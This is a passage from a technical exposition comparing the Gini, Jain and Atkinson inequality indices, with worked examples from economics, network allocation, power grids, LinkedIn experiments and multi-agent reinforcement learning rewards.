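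The Atkinson index cannot behave this way, because each agent's contribution to the EDE depends only on that agent's own share. At ε = 1, the EDE is the geometric mean (for three agents, the cube root of the product of their shares). It falls from 34.8 to 33.8 in region A and stays at 49.3 in region B. Since the regions are the same size, the EDE for all six agents is the square root of the product of the two regional EDEs, so it must also fall, from 41.4 to 40.8. The overall mean is still 45, so the index rises.

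*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, defines an index as subgroup consistent if overall inequality must rise when inequality rises in one group and does not fall in any other, while the sizes and means of the groups stay the same. The handbook notes that the Atkinson measures have this property and the Gini coefficient does not. Cowell and Fiorio (2011), in *Inequality decompositions*, treat it as a minimal requirement for any index used to break inequality down by group.

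Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, identified which indices can be used to calculate overall inequality from each group's size, mean and inequality. They must be rescaled versions of indices that split exactly into within-group and between-group parts. The Atkinson index meets this condition. The Jain index does too, because it is a rescaled version of half the squared coefficient of variation, which splits in this way.

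The usual breakdown of the Gini coefficient has three terms. The between-group term is the G that would remain if everyone received their group's mean, and the within-group term is a weighted sum of each group's own G. The third term is the remainder, which appears when the groups' ranges overlap. In the example, region A has the lower mean, but its richest agent has more than anyone in region B. The gaps between that agent and the three agents in region B total 60 units before the change and 48 after, so the overlap term falls from 0.074 to 0.059, while the within-group term rises by only 0.001. If every agent in one region had less than every agent in the other, there would be no overlap and the problem would disappear.

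Economists disagree about whether the overlap term is a defect. According to Komarova's *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026), Mookherjee and Shorrocks (1982) found the term hard to interpret economically, whereas Lambert and Decoster (2005) showed that it reflects the coefficient's sensitivity to overlap and is not a fault of any one formula. Other economists use a related term to measure stratification, the degree to which groups occupy separate layers of the distribution.

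Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, use a set of axioms to derive a new breakdown with only a within-group term and a between-group term, which add up to G. The breakdown does not change G itself, so it cannot make the coefficient subgroup consistent. In the example G falls, so at least one of the two terms must fall, even though neither region's G has fallen and both means are unchanged. *Inequality decomposition analysis, the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient* compares the standard breakdown with another alternative and finds that the standard one has the advantage of a between-group term that changes only when the relative difference between group means changes.

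In 1988, Frank Cowell argued that the Gini coefficient can be a bad measure of inequality, using examples in which inequality rises in every group but falls overall. Xu replies that there is no contradiction, because the fall in the overall Gini coefficient is a gain for the population as a whole, while the rise within each group is a loss for that group considered on its own.

The reply is logically sound but of little help to an auditor. An audit of region A would show that G had risen and the poorest agent had lost a quarter of their share, while an audit of the whole system would show a clear improvement. A learning agent trained to lower the overall G would be rewarded for this change. An auditor who relies on this index therefore needs both regional and system-wide scores, since neither can stand in for the other.

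An auditor can use the Atkinson index to ensure that a rise in inequality within one region raises measured inequality overall, but this is guaranteed only while the regional means stay the same. If the allocator also moves resources from the richer region to the poorer one, any of the three indices can show lower overall inequality even though inequality has risen within both regions.

### Different Lorenz curves with the same coefficient

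Another common criticism is that very different distributions can have the same G, because differently shaped Lorenz curves can enclose the same area. In the table, four agents share 120 units in four ways, each with a G of 0.25. The second row is the running example multiplied by three.

| Allocation | Poorest 1/4 | Poorest 1/2 | Poorest 3/4 | G | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 40, 40, 40) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.750 |
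| (12, 24, 36, 48) | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.25 | 0.833 |
| (15, 15, 45, 45) | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.800 |
| (20, 20, 20, 60) | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.750 |

G is the same for the first allocation, where one agent gets nothing, and the last, where one agent gets half of everything, although most people would probably respond to them differently. Two different Lorenz curves with the same G must cross, because if one were above the other somewhere and never below it, the area between it and the line of equality would be smaller.

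The usual reply is that any single number has this limitation, and the table supports it: the Jain index is also the same for the first and last allocations. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 distinguishes them, with values of 1 and 0.123, but it cannot distinguish (0, 40, 40, 40) from (0, 0, 0, 120), because both contain a zero. Replacing G with another index therefore only changes which allocations receive the same value. Reporting the smallest share or a few points of the Lorenz curve alongside G would distinguish all four rows.

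## The Atkinson index: equality measured by lost welfare

In *On the measurement of inequality* (1970), Atkinson derived his index from a social welfare function. By contrast, economists worked out the welfare function behind the Gini coefficient long after Gini had proposed it.

### From a welfare function to an index

The function assigns each share x a value u(x), and social welfare is the average of these values:

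u(x) = x^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or log x when ε = 1

This is the α-fairness formula with ε in place of α. When ε is above 0, each extra unit adds less value than the one before, so a unit raises welfare more if it goes to a poorer agent. The formula does not use ranks. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, points out that u expresses the views of an independent judge who compares distributions, not how satisfied the agents are.

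The EDE, the equal share that would give the same welfare, is then

EDE = (Σx^(1−ε) / N)^(1/(1−ε)) when ε ≠ 1

EDE = (x1 × x2 × ... × xN)^(1/N) when ε = 1

The second formula is the geometric mean. As ε grows without limit, the EDE approaches the smallest share. The Atkinson index is the fraction by which the EDE falls short of the mean:

A = 1 − EDE / mean

The running example (4, 8, 12, 16) has a mean of 10. At ε = 1, the product of the shares is 6,144 and its fourth root is 8.85, so A = 1 − 8.85/10 = 0.115.

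| ε | The EDE is | EDE | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the ordinary mean | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | the squared average of the square roots | 9.44 | 0.056 |
| 1 | the geometric mean | 8.85 | 0.115 |
| 2 | the harmonic mean | 7.68 | 0.232 |
| Approaching infinity | the smallest share | 4 | 0.600 |

The value 0.115 means that 88.5% of the total, shared equally, would give the same welfare. A judge with ε = 1 would be indifferent between the actual division of 40 units and an equal division of 35.4. A judge with ε = 2 would accept an equal division of as little as 30.7.

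The mean multiplied by 1 − A equals the EDE, so the index also implies how much the total must grow to offset a loss of equality. In Creedy's example, A rises from 0.25 to 0.30, which lowers the equality score, 1 − A, from 0.75 to 0.70. The mean would have to grow by about 7% to keep the EDE unchanged.

Creedy suggests making a value of A easier to picture by finding a very small group with the same index. At ε = 1, two agents who split a total 73 to 27 have the same A as the running example. Incomes are usually less equal than that. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) gives the mean log deviation of United States incomes in 2024 as 0.32. The mean log deviation is the logarithm of the mean minus the mean of the logarithms, and it converts to the Atkinson index at ε = 1 through A = 1 − e^(−0.32) = 0.27. Two people would have to split their combined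 income 84 to 16 to have the same index.

When shares are nearly equal, A is approximately ε × CV²/2 and the Jain index is approximately 1 − CV², so the two carry almost the same information. In the fish market of Danassis and colleagues, for example, the Atkinson-based score of 0.99 added very little to the Jain index of 0.98.

As with the Jain index, giving one agent more can make the allocation look less equal. At ε = 1, a small gain lowers A if the agent has less than the mean, which is 10 in the running example, and raises A if the agent has more. The threshold rises to 10.6 at ε = 0.5 and falls to 8.8 at ε = 2. Giving an extra unit to the agent with 12 raises A from 0.115 to 0.119 at ε = 1, but it also raises the EDE from 8.85 to 9.03. The EDE cannot fall when someone gains and nobody loses, so it is a safer guide than A when the total can change.

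### Inequality aversion as a leaky transfer

Atkinson's function determines how large a loss is acceptable when an allocator moves units from a richer agent to a poorer one and some are lost on the way. Under this function, an extra unit for an agent with x is worth x^(−ε). Moving a small amount to that agent from one with twice as much is therefore worthwhile if at least 1/2^ε of it arrives.

| ε | Richer agent has 2 times as much | 4 times | 10 times |
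|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The fractions are exact only for very small transfers. If the agent with 16 gives up a whole unit at ε = 1, the agent with 8 must receive 0.533 of it to keep welfare constant, because 15 × 8.533 = 16 × 8.

Creedy traces this thought experiment to Atkinson's 1970 paper. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) presents the economist Arthur Okun's 1975 version, in which one family earns $45,000 and four families earn $5,000 each. The government takes $4,000 from the rich family to divide among the poor ones. Okun was willing to lose up to 60% of the money, at which point each poor family would receive $400 instead of $1,000. Gaspar and colleagues calculate that this limit implies an ε of about 0.43.

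Answers vary widely between people, and between questions put to the same people. Gaspar and colleagues describe a survey of 3,000 Finnish adults by Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo. It asked whether they would support a transfer from the top tenth of earners to the bottom tenth if some of the money were lost on the way, and the share lost varied between groups of respondents. Even when only half was lost, fewer than 30% were in favour, which puts the median ε below 0.5. When the same respondents chose between hypothetical income distributions, most picked the least unequal one, which implies a median of 3 or more. Gaspar and colleagues say the reasons for such gaps are not fully understood.

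### Why ε belongs in the result

Data about an allocation cannot determine ε, because ε expresses how much someone would give up for equality. Surveys can show what people think, but an analyst still has to decide whose opinions count and which question best elicits them.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. For example, 40 units can be divided among four agents as (4, 12, 12, 12), which leaves one agent far behind, or as (7, 7, 7, 19), which puts one far ahead.

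| Allocation | A at ε = 0.5 | A at ε = 1 | A at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 12, 12, 12) | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.200 |
| (7, 7, 7, 19) | 0.055 | 0.102 | 0.169 |

The first allocation is more equal when ε is below about 1.4, and the second is more equal above that. As ε rises, the index gives more weight to the shortfall of the agent with 4 units and less to the surplus of the agent with 19. A researcher who tried several values of ε and published only one could choose which allocation appears more equal.

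Reporting the index at more than one value of ε is a simple safeguard. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (Sweeney, 2025) compares what 21 simulated power generators earn under three market designs. The baseline design, in which prices vary by location, has an A of 0.437 at ε = 0.5 and 0.722 at ε = 1. At the same two values of ε, one alternative scores 0.051 and 0.104, and the other scores 0.345 and 0.618. The three designs rank in the same order at both values, so readers who disagree about ε within that range can probably still agree on the ranking.

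*The arithmetic-harmonic inequality index* (2026) instead treats the case ε = 2 as an index of its own and calls this value a natural threshold between moderate and high inequality aversion. The harmonic mean is convenient to calculate, but that is a weak reason to choose ε = 2, which implies that a small transfer from one agent to another with a tenth as much is worth making even if 99% of it is lost on the way.

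The Atkinson family itself involves value judgements, beyond the choice of ε. Creedy notes that some people may not regard a transfer from the richest person to the second richest as equalising, since it moves the second richest further from everyone else. Yet such a transfer reduces measured inequality for every ε above 0.

### When an agent receives nothing

At ε = 1 or above, if even one agent receives nothing, the EDE is 0 and A is 1, however much the other agents have. At ε = 1, this is because the EDE is the geometric mean, and a single zero share makes the product zero. Suppose an allocator in the benchmark of Shi and colleagues gave no tasks to one of the 12 recipients and divided them equally among the other 11. Its Gini coefficient would be only 0.083, but its Atkinson index would be 1, the worst possible value.

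Taken literally, A = 1 implies that giving every agent a millionth of a unit would be better than the allocation (0, 10, 10, 10). This ranking may be defensible for drinking water but is hard to defend for a share of mathematics problems.

Below ε = 1, zeros don't cause this problem. If k of N agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the equality score 1 − A is (k/N)^(ε/(1−ε)). At ε = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the score is k/N, the same as the Jain index, so the allocation (0, 10, 10, 10) scores 0.75. The score for this allocation drops quickly as ε approaches 1, and is 0.075 at ε = 0.9.

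Analysts who want to keep ε = 1 often add a small constant to every share, but the result then depends heavily on the constant, as it does for (0, 10, 10, 10).

| Constant added to each share | A at ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 0.000001 | 0.98 |

Adding a constant also breaks scale invariance. If the shares are in hours and the constant is 0.01, A is 0.76, but converting the hours to minutes before adding 0.01 gives 0.91.

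In a large group, adding the constant can hide the problem. If one of 500 agents gets nothing and the others get 10 each, adding 0.000001 gives an A of 0.03, whereas the exact value is 1. Neither value is a good description of a group in which one member gets nothing.

Such adjustments are common. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* reports that the World Bank's Poverty and Inequality Platform replaces zero incomes with one. *Fairboard* (2026), which measures how evenly AI models for healthcare perform across patients, shifts the minimum to 0.000001 for measures that are undefined at zero. Its Atkinson index does not need the adjustment because it uses ε = 0.5.

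Dropping the zeros is worse. At ε = 1, Sweeney averages the logarithms over positive outcomes only but compares the result with the mean of all outcomes. For (0, 10, 10, 10), this gives an EDE of 10, a mean of 7.5 and an A of −0.33, although the thesis states that A lies between 0 and 1. The allocation looks even better when more agents receive nothing, with A falling to −1 for (0, 0, 10, 10) and −3 for (0, 0, 0, 10). Dropping the zeros from the mean as well gives A = 0 in all three cases, indicating perfect equality.

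The rule may not have affected Sweeney's published figures, because all 21 generators had net revenues of at least zero under every design. He sets negative net revenues to zero before computing the index, so the average of the logarithms would have left out any generator that lost money.

A sounder approach is to report how many agents received nothing and compute A for the whole group at an ε below 1. Negative rewards also have no logarithm, so they need a separate solution.

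### LinkedIn's product experiments

The professional network LinkedIn has applied the index on a large scale. Like most internet companies, it runs A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a new version of a feature and a control group keeps the old one. Companies usually compare the two groups' averages, which can hide unequal effects on individual users. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a website whose ten users each visit once a day. A new feature could double average visits by doubling everyone's, or by more than quadrupling some users' visits and reducing others'.

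They therefore also computed each group's Atkinson index for quantities such as visits or job applications, and tested whether the difference between the groups was larger than chance would produce. Fortune (2020) reported that LinkedIn had begun to check every change to its service this way.

Several properties of the index made it suitable. Replication invariance meant that growth in the number of members would not by itself change the result. Scale invariance allowed comparisons between periods of different length, provided each member's share of the activity stayed the same. Daily figures contain more zeros than monthly ones, so they can look less equal even if members' habits are the same. The index also requires only the sums of x and x^(1−ε), which many computers can calculate in parts and then combine.

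The same sums can be used to estimate A for the whole site when an experiment covers only some members. Suppose three equally large groups make 1, 6 and 8 visits per person, and a feature offered to the two more active groups raises the middle group's visits from 6 to 8. At ε = 0.5, A falls from 0.005 to 0 among those who took part. Across all three groups it rises from 0.124 to 0.131, because the least active members are now further below the average. The EDE also rises, from 4.4 to 4.9, because the middle group makes more visits and no group makes fewer.

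Saint-Jacques and colleagues proposed choosing ε by asking decision-makers a version of the leaky-transfer question. The respondent imagines running a company that expects a million visits a week, 95% of them from half the users. Engineers can bring the split to 70/30, but the company would lose some visits. The respondent then gives the lowest weekly total they would accept. An answer of 900,000 implies an ε of about 0.22, 749,000 implies 0.5, and 476,000 implies 1. The paper tests its statistical formula at values of ε from 0.01 to 0.99 but does not give the ε used for its published findings.

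Saint-Jacques and colleagues interpret a rise of 0.01 in A as a change the decision-maker would give up 1% of visits to avoid. This is accurate only when A is close to 0, because the equivalent loss is 0.01/(1 − A). If A is already 0.5, the decision-maker would give up 2%.

Each month, a team reviewed the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and met the people who had run them. After more than a year and thousands of experiments, the researchers found that effects on inequality were often unintended. Some changes affected certain users without changing the average. In one case, promoting a feature did no harm to the rest of the site on average but made engagement less equal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Improvements in speed and reliability tended to help the least active members most, as did a version of the app for slow connections.

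The main example is a feature that notified job seekers within minutes of a suitable vacancy. It made engagement more equal, and it raised engagement more among members with weak professional networks (6.72%), who were less likely to hear about vacancies from people they knew, than among those with strong ones (2.66%). The researchers multiplied their results by random numbers to protect confidential data, so the percentages are reliable for the direction of the effects but not their size.

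Bundling notifications for the most active members also reduced inequality, as did sending them fewer. If these members visited less and nobody else visited more, the lower A would reflect only a loss of visits, and the EDE would fall. The EDE does not measure whether more visits are good for the people who make them.

The index cannot guarantee that changes do not put minority groups at a disadvantage, which Fortune described as the purpose of the tests. It is anonymous, meaning that it ignores who receives each share. If one group's shares change from 4 and 16 to 7 and 14, and another's change from 8 and 12 to 8 and 11, A falls from 0.115 to 0.036 at ε = 1. Both groups averaged 10 before the change, but afterwards the first averages 10.5 and the second 9.5. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore present their method as a complement to comparisons between groups. Unlike those comparisons,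 it can detect a widening gap that nobody had thought to monitor, such as the one between well-connected and poorly connected members.

*Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), a case study of Twitter that cites the LinkedIn work, argues that making outcomes more equal across all users can also help make them fairer between demographic groups. LinkedIn researchers built another tool to identify which groups of users an experiment affects differently.

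## What the index is computed on: amounts, demands and rewards

The Jain, Gini and Atkinson indices weight large and small shares differently, but the quantity they are computed on often affects the result more than the choice of index. *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) lists six possible inputs for computer networks alone: response time, response time per link, throughput, throughput multiplied by the number of links, throughput divided by response time, and the fraction of each user's demand that the network meets.

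Their network example shows how much J can depend on the quantity it is computed on. Several users share one path, and each has a limit on how many packets they can have in transit at once. Response time depends on the total number of packets on the path, so it is the same for everyone, and J computed on response time is 1 whatever the limits are. Throughput is proportional to each user's limit, so if the limits are 4, 8, 12 and 16 packets, J computed on throughput is 0.833.

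### Amounts received or demands met

*A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (Fossati, Moretti and Secci, 2017) gives an example in which three users ask for 3, 13 and 2 units, but only 10 are available. Proportional division gives each user about 56% of their demand, or 1.67, 7.22 and 1.11 units. Max-min division meets the two smaller demands in full and gives the remaining 5 units to the user who asked for 13.

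Fossati and colleagues report a Jain index of 1 for proportional division and 0.88 for max-min division. The Atkinson-based equality score reverses the order, with 0.84 for proportional division and 0.97 for max-min. They attribute the difference to the indices, associating Jain's with proportional division and Atkinson's with max-min fairness.

The Jain and Atkinson indices had different inputs. The paper's formula for Jain's index (J) divides each share by the user's demand, while its Atkinson scores match those computed from the raw amounts at ε = 0.5. Computing every index on both inputs removes the disagreement between them.

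| Input | Equality score | Proportional | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts | J | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Amounts | 1 − G | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Amounts | 1 − A (ε = 0.5) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Fractions of demand | J | 1 | 0.88 |
| Fractions of demand | 1 − G | 1 | 0.83 |
| Fractions of demand | 1 − A (ε = 0.5) | 1 | 0.96 |

All three scores are higher for max-min division than for proportional division when computed on amounts, and lower when computed on fractions of demand. Fossati and colleagues also tested three other ways of dividing the 10 units. Given the same input, all three indices rank the five divisions in the same order.

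Other inputs are reasonable, such as unmet demand, which is the number of units each user asked for but did not get. The constrained equal losses rule makes these shortfalls as equal as possible. Here, it gives all 10 units to the user who asked for 13, leaving shortfalls of 3, 3 and 2.

Fossati and colleagues propose a measure of satisfaction for users who know each other's demands. The user who asked for 13 units will get at least 5 of the 10 available, because the other two want only 5 between them, and can get at most 10. The other users have minimums of 0 and maximums of 3 and 2. A user's satisfaction is the position of their allocation between these limits, from 0% at the minimum to 100% at the maximum. Giving everyone 50% satisfaction produces the allocation (1.5, 7.5, 1), called the mood value.

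| J computed on | Max-min (3, 5, 2) | Proportional (1.67, 7.22, 1.11) | Mood value (1.5, 7.5, 1) | Equal losses (0, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts | **0.877** | 0.593 | 0.560 | 0.333 |
| Fractions of demand | 0.882 | **1** | 0.995 | 0.333 |
| Satisfaction | 0.667 | 0.990 | **1** | 0.333 |
| Unmet demand | 0.333 | 0.593 | 0.637 | **0.970** |

Each input gives the highest J to a different division. Replacing J with the Gini coefficient or the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 would not change which division comes top in any row, so the input alone determines the result here.

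Leaving out a division can be as misleading as including one. In the example from Jain's 1994 paper, three connections carried 50, 30 and 75 megabits per second, while the ideal allocation was 100, 40 and 15. Dividing each throughput by its ideal gives a J of 0.504. On raw throughput, J is 0.887 for the actual allocation and 0.677 for the ideal one, so an engineer who skipped the division would conclude that the actual allocation was fairer than the ideal.

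When Jain, Chiu and Hawe measure allocations as fractions of demand, they count anything above 100% as 100%, because units that a user did not ask for do not make that user happier. If the ideal amounts in the 1994 example were demands, this cap would remove the third connection's surplus and raise J from 0.504 to 0.931.

The choice of input can also favour one allocator in a comparison. When J and G are computed on quota per unit of contribution, the scheduler of Du and colleagues is more equal on both than random, round-robin and max-min allocation. But the scheduler is designed to equalise this ratio, except where an agent's cap prevents this. On raw quota, max-min allocation would be perfectly equal, giving each of the 500 agents 2 of the 1,000 units. The comparison confirms that the scheduler works as designed, but it is not independent evidence that the scheduler is fairer.

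Ratios also need a rule for agents whose denominator is zero. Du and colleagues set the ratio to 0 for an agent who has contributed nothing. If 50 of the 500 agents contributed nothing and received nothing, and all the others received the same quota per unit of contribution, J would be 0.9, even though quotas were exactly proportional to contributions. Leaving those 50 agents out and reporting their number would be clearer.

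### Energy accepted and energy refused

Many quantities have an upper limit, so an analyst can measure either what agents get or how far they fall short of that limit. Quessongo, Gebbran and Unsihuay-Vila (2026), in *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow*, use both in a simulation of a local power grid with 15 solar and 8 wind generators. When the grid cannot carry all their output, the operator has to curtail some of it. They compute J on the fraction of each producer's available energy that the grid accepts, and G on the megawatt-hours that the operator curtails.

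| Condition | Energy refused | J on fraction accepted | G on energy refused | Estimated J on fraction refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 9.7% | 0.9985 | 0.124 | 0.88 |
| Mixed congestion | 14.8% | 0.9965 | 0.170 | 0.90 |
| High solar | 25.5% | 0.9920 | 0.110 | 0.94 |
| High wind | 19.2% | 0.9817 | 0.422 | 0.75 |

In high wind, the allocation is nearly equal by J but considerably unequal by G. Quessongo and colleagues explain that congestion concentrates some of the refusals on producers in weaker parts of the grid even when J is high. High solar output is the most equal of the four conditions by G but only the third most equal by J.

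The last column is a rough estimate of J for the fraction refused, assuming all producers have the same amount of available energy. It ranks high solar first and high wind last, as the Gini coefficient does. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the switch between accepted and refused energy, not from the formulas.

In a smaller example, two producers can each supply 100 megawatt-hours a day. On Monday the grid accepts 50 from one and 70 from the other, and on Tuesday it accepts 80 and 95.

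| | Accepted | J | G | Refused | J | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (50, 70) | 0.973 | 0.083 | (50, 30) | 0.941 | 0.125 |
| Tuesday | (80, 95) | 0.993 | 0.043 | (20, 5) | 0.735 | 0.300 |

Accepted energy is shared more equally on Tuesday than on Monday, but refused energy is shared less equally. The gap between the producers is the same in both columns, 20 on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, but each index depends on the size of the gap relative to the column's mean. On Tuesday the mean is 87.5 for accepted energy and 12.5 for refused energy, so G is seven times as large for refused energy. The Atkinson ranking of the two days also reverses between the columns.

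Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, showed that no scale-invariant index always ranks attainments and shortfalls in the same order. Some measures of absolute inequality, which use the gaps in their original units, do give consistent rankings. One is the variance, which in the example falls from 100 on Monday to 56 on Tuesday whichever column the analyst uses.

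The Atkinson index, computed on attainments, gives extra weight to transfers among the worst-off. An agent with a small attainment has a large shortfall, so computing the index on shortfalls instead gives the extra weight to transfers among the best-off. Lambert and Zheng's 2010 slides explain that, within a broad class of absolute indices that do not use ranks, none can both favor transfers among the worst-off in this way and rank distributions the same way on attainments and shortfalls.

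Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2022), in *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*, raise a further objection to absolute measures. As the mean approaches its limit, agents have less room to differ, so the gaps tend to shrink automatically. They propose dividing the observed inequality by the maximum possible with the same mean. On Monday the mean accepted is 60, and the most unequal allocation is (100, 20), with a gap of 80. The actual gap of 20 is 25% of that. On Tuesday the most unequal allocation is (100, 75), with a gap of 25, and the actual gap of 15 is 60% of that. Like the variance, this measure gives the same answer for accepted and refused energy, but it ranks Monday as more equal, whereas the variance ranks Tuesday as more equal. Requiring consistency therefore narrows the choice of measure but still leaves more than one option.

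Quessongo and colleagues omit both indices for two conditions in which the grid refused almost nothing, because they consider the values numerically unstable. This is a good reason to omit G, which divides by the total energy refused, but not J. When the grid accepts nearly everything, all the fractions are close to 1, and so is J.

### Moving the zero point

All three indices are scale-invariant, but adding the same number to every share changes them. Adding c to each share raises the mean but leaves the gaps between shares the same, so G is multiplied by mean/(mean + c). The CV changes by the same factor, and J changes with it. The table shows this for the running example.

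| Added to each share | Allocation | J | G | A (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | (0, 4, 8, 12) | 0.643 | 0.417 | 1 |
| −3 | (1, 5, 9, 13) | 0.710 | 0.357 | 0.297 |
| 0 | (4, 8, 12, 16) | 0.833 | 0.250 | 0.115 |
| 10 | (14, 18, 22, 26) | 0.952 | 0.125 | 0.026 |
| 90 | (94, 98, 102, 106) | 0.998 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

Jain, Chiu and Hawe proved that giving every user the same extra amount raises J unless the shares are already equal, and they regarded this as desirable. It is reasonable when users actually receive more. For example, four customers with 94 to 106 hours of computing time are in a more equal position than four with 4 to 16 hours. The property is a problem when the extra amount comes only from moving the zero point of the scale. This can happen with the rewards of a learning agent, which often have no natural zero, unlike tasks, hours and dollars received.

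A reward exists to guide training, and different numbers can guide it equally well. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) proves that multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it at every step, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, if every episode has 50 steps, adding 2 to the reward at each step adds 100 to the total under every policy, so the best policy stays the same. But adding a constant does change an index computed on the totals. A researcher could bring J as close to 1 as they liked by adding a large enough constant, without changing what any agent does.

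The condition on length matters, for example, in the fish market of Danassis and colleagues, where an episode ends early if a stock runs out. Adding a positive constant to each step's reward would give the agent extra reward for keeping the stocks from running out, so its best policy might change along with the index.

Researchers also often add small bonuses for progress, such as moving closer to a goal, to speed up training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues about bonuses that do not change the optimal policy. Each bonus must equal the discounted score of the new situation minus the score of the old one. These bonuses change every policy's discounted total by the same constant, but the constant depends on where the agent starts. Agents that start in different places can have different constants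 added to their totals, which may raise or lower the index.

Rescaling one agent's reward has a similar effect. Suppose each agent in the running example learns from its own reward, and a programmer multiplies the first agent's reward by 4. The agent has no reason to behave differently, but the totals change from (4, 8, 12, 16) to (16, 8, 12, 16). J rises from 0.833 to 0.939, G falls from 0.250 to 0.135 and A falls from 0.115 to 0.037. (If the agents instead learn to maximise the sum of all their rewards, the change gives the first agent's original reward four times as much weight, and behaviour may change too.) An index on rewards is therefore meaningful only if a unit of reward represents the same thing for every agent.

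### Negative rewards

*FairTest* looks for episodes in which several learning agents fare unequally. The zero point matters a great deal in one of its cases, a Predator-Prey game in which three predators chase one prey. At each step, a predator's reward is minus its distance from the prey, so no total can be above zero. The threshold for a fairness failure in this game is a J of 0.80.

The paper describes a chase in which two predators stay close to the prey and the third falls far behind. Suppose their total rewards are (−5, −5, −90). The sum is −100 and the sum of squares is 8,150, so Jain's index is 10,000 / (3 × 8,150) = 0.41. The Gini formula gives −0.57 because it divides the positive gaps between predators by a negative sum. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 is undefined.

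J looks normal here only because squaring removes the minus signs. The totals (5, 5, 90) also give 0.41, even though the agent with 90 is the best off and the agent with −90 in the chase is the worst off. *FairTest* interprets the lowest possible J, which is 1/3 for three agents, as one agent receiving the whole reward. With the chase's negative rewards, it would mean that one agent bore the whole penalty.

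Adding a constant can change which of two episodes looks less fair. In the table, one predator lags behind in the first episode, and two lag behind in the second while one stays close.

| Added to each total | One predator lags | J | Two predators lag | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−5, −5, −90) | 0.41 | (−5, −90, −90) | 0.70 |
| 100 | (95, 95, 10) | 0.73 | (95, 10, 10) | 0.48 |
| 200 | (195, 195, 110) | 0.95 | (195, 110, 110) | 0.92 |

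With the original rewards, the episode with one laggard has the lower J. Adding 100 to the rewards gives the other episode the lower J, and after adding 200, neither would count as a failure. The reversal is the same problem as with accepted and refused energy, because distance from the prey is a shortfall and 100 minus that distance is an attainment. Adding 100 also gives the first episode ordinary-looking values for the other indices (G = 0.28, A = 0.33).

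The original figures have a reasonable defence. The minus signs cancel, so J on the rewards equals J on the predators' total distances, and distance does have a natural zero. The index therefore measures how evenly the predators share the distance from the prey. It is less clear that this is the right thing to equalise. Totals of (−1, −1, −4) fail with a J of 0.67, although all three predators are very close to the prey. Totals of (−50, −50, −90) pass with 0.92, although the gap between the predators' totals is more than ten times as wide.

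A mixture of positive and negative totals is worse, because they can cancel. With (−10, 0, 0, 20), J is 0.05, below its usual minimum of 1/4 for four agents, and G is 2.25. If the totals sum to zero, J is 0 and G is undefined. Jain, Chiu and Hawe required all entries to be non-negative and said they were still investigating an extension to negative ones.

Economists face the same difficulty with business losses and debts. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019) note that negative incomes can push the Lorenz curve below the horizontal axis and the Gini coefficient above 1. *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game*, which simulates players who can win or lose wealth, uses the ordinary coefficient only when everyone's wealth has the same sign. When the signs are mixed, it uses a version with a different normalisation.

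Université Laval's *Distributive Analysis and Negative Incomes* recommends absolute measures when the mean is zero or negative and relative indices fail. The standard deviation of the rewards (−5, −5, −90) is 40, and adding a constant to every reward does not change it. It depends on the unit, so it can be used to compare episodes of the same game but not different games. The analyst can also replace the reward with a quantity that has a natural zero and a clear meaning, such as the number of captures each predator takes part in.

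### The period over which shares add up

The last choice is the period over which to total each agent's allocation. Suppose two agents have sole use of a machine on alternate days. On any one day, one agent has everything and the other nothing, so J is 0.5, the lowest possible value for two agents. Over a fortnight, each has the machine for seven days, so J is 1. Jain's 1994 paper allows for both calculations, computing fairness at a given moment from throughput at that moment and overall fairness from overall throughput.

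The two calculations can rank schedules differently. If the agents instead split every day 60 to 40, J is 0.96 both for each day and over the fortnight. This split scores higher than taking turns when J is computed daily, but lower when it is computed over the fortnight. The longer period averages out inequality that alternates between agents, but not a constant advantage.

When the entries are amounts, measuring over a longer period tends to make allocations look more equal. The Gini coefficient for the whole period cannot exceed the average of the daily coefficients, weighted by each day's total, because daily gaps between two recipients add up if they run in the same direction and otherwise at least partly cancel. The same bound holds for the Atkinson index and the CV.

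Ratios do not follow this rule. Suppose a solar producer generates 10 units, all at midday, while a wind producer generates 10 at midday and 10 at night. If the grid refuses 40% of everyone's output at midday and nothing at night, it treats both producers equally at every hour. But over the whole day, the solar producer loses 40% of its output and the wind producer loses only 20%.

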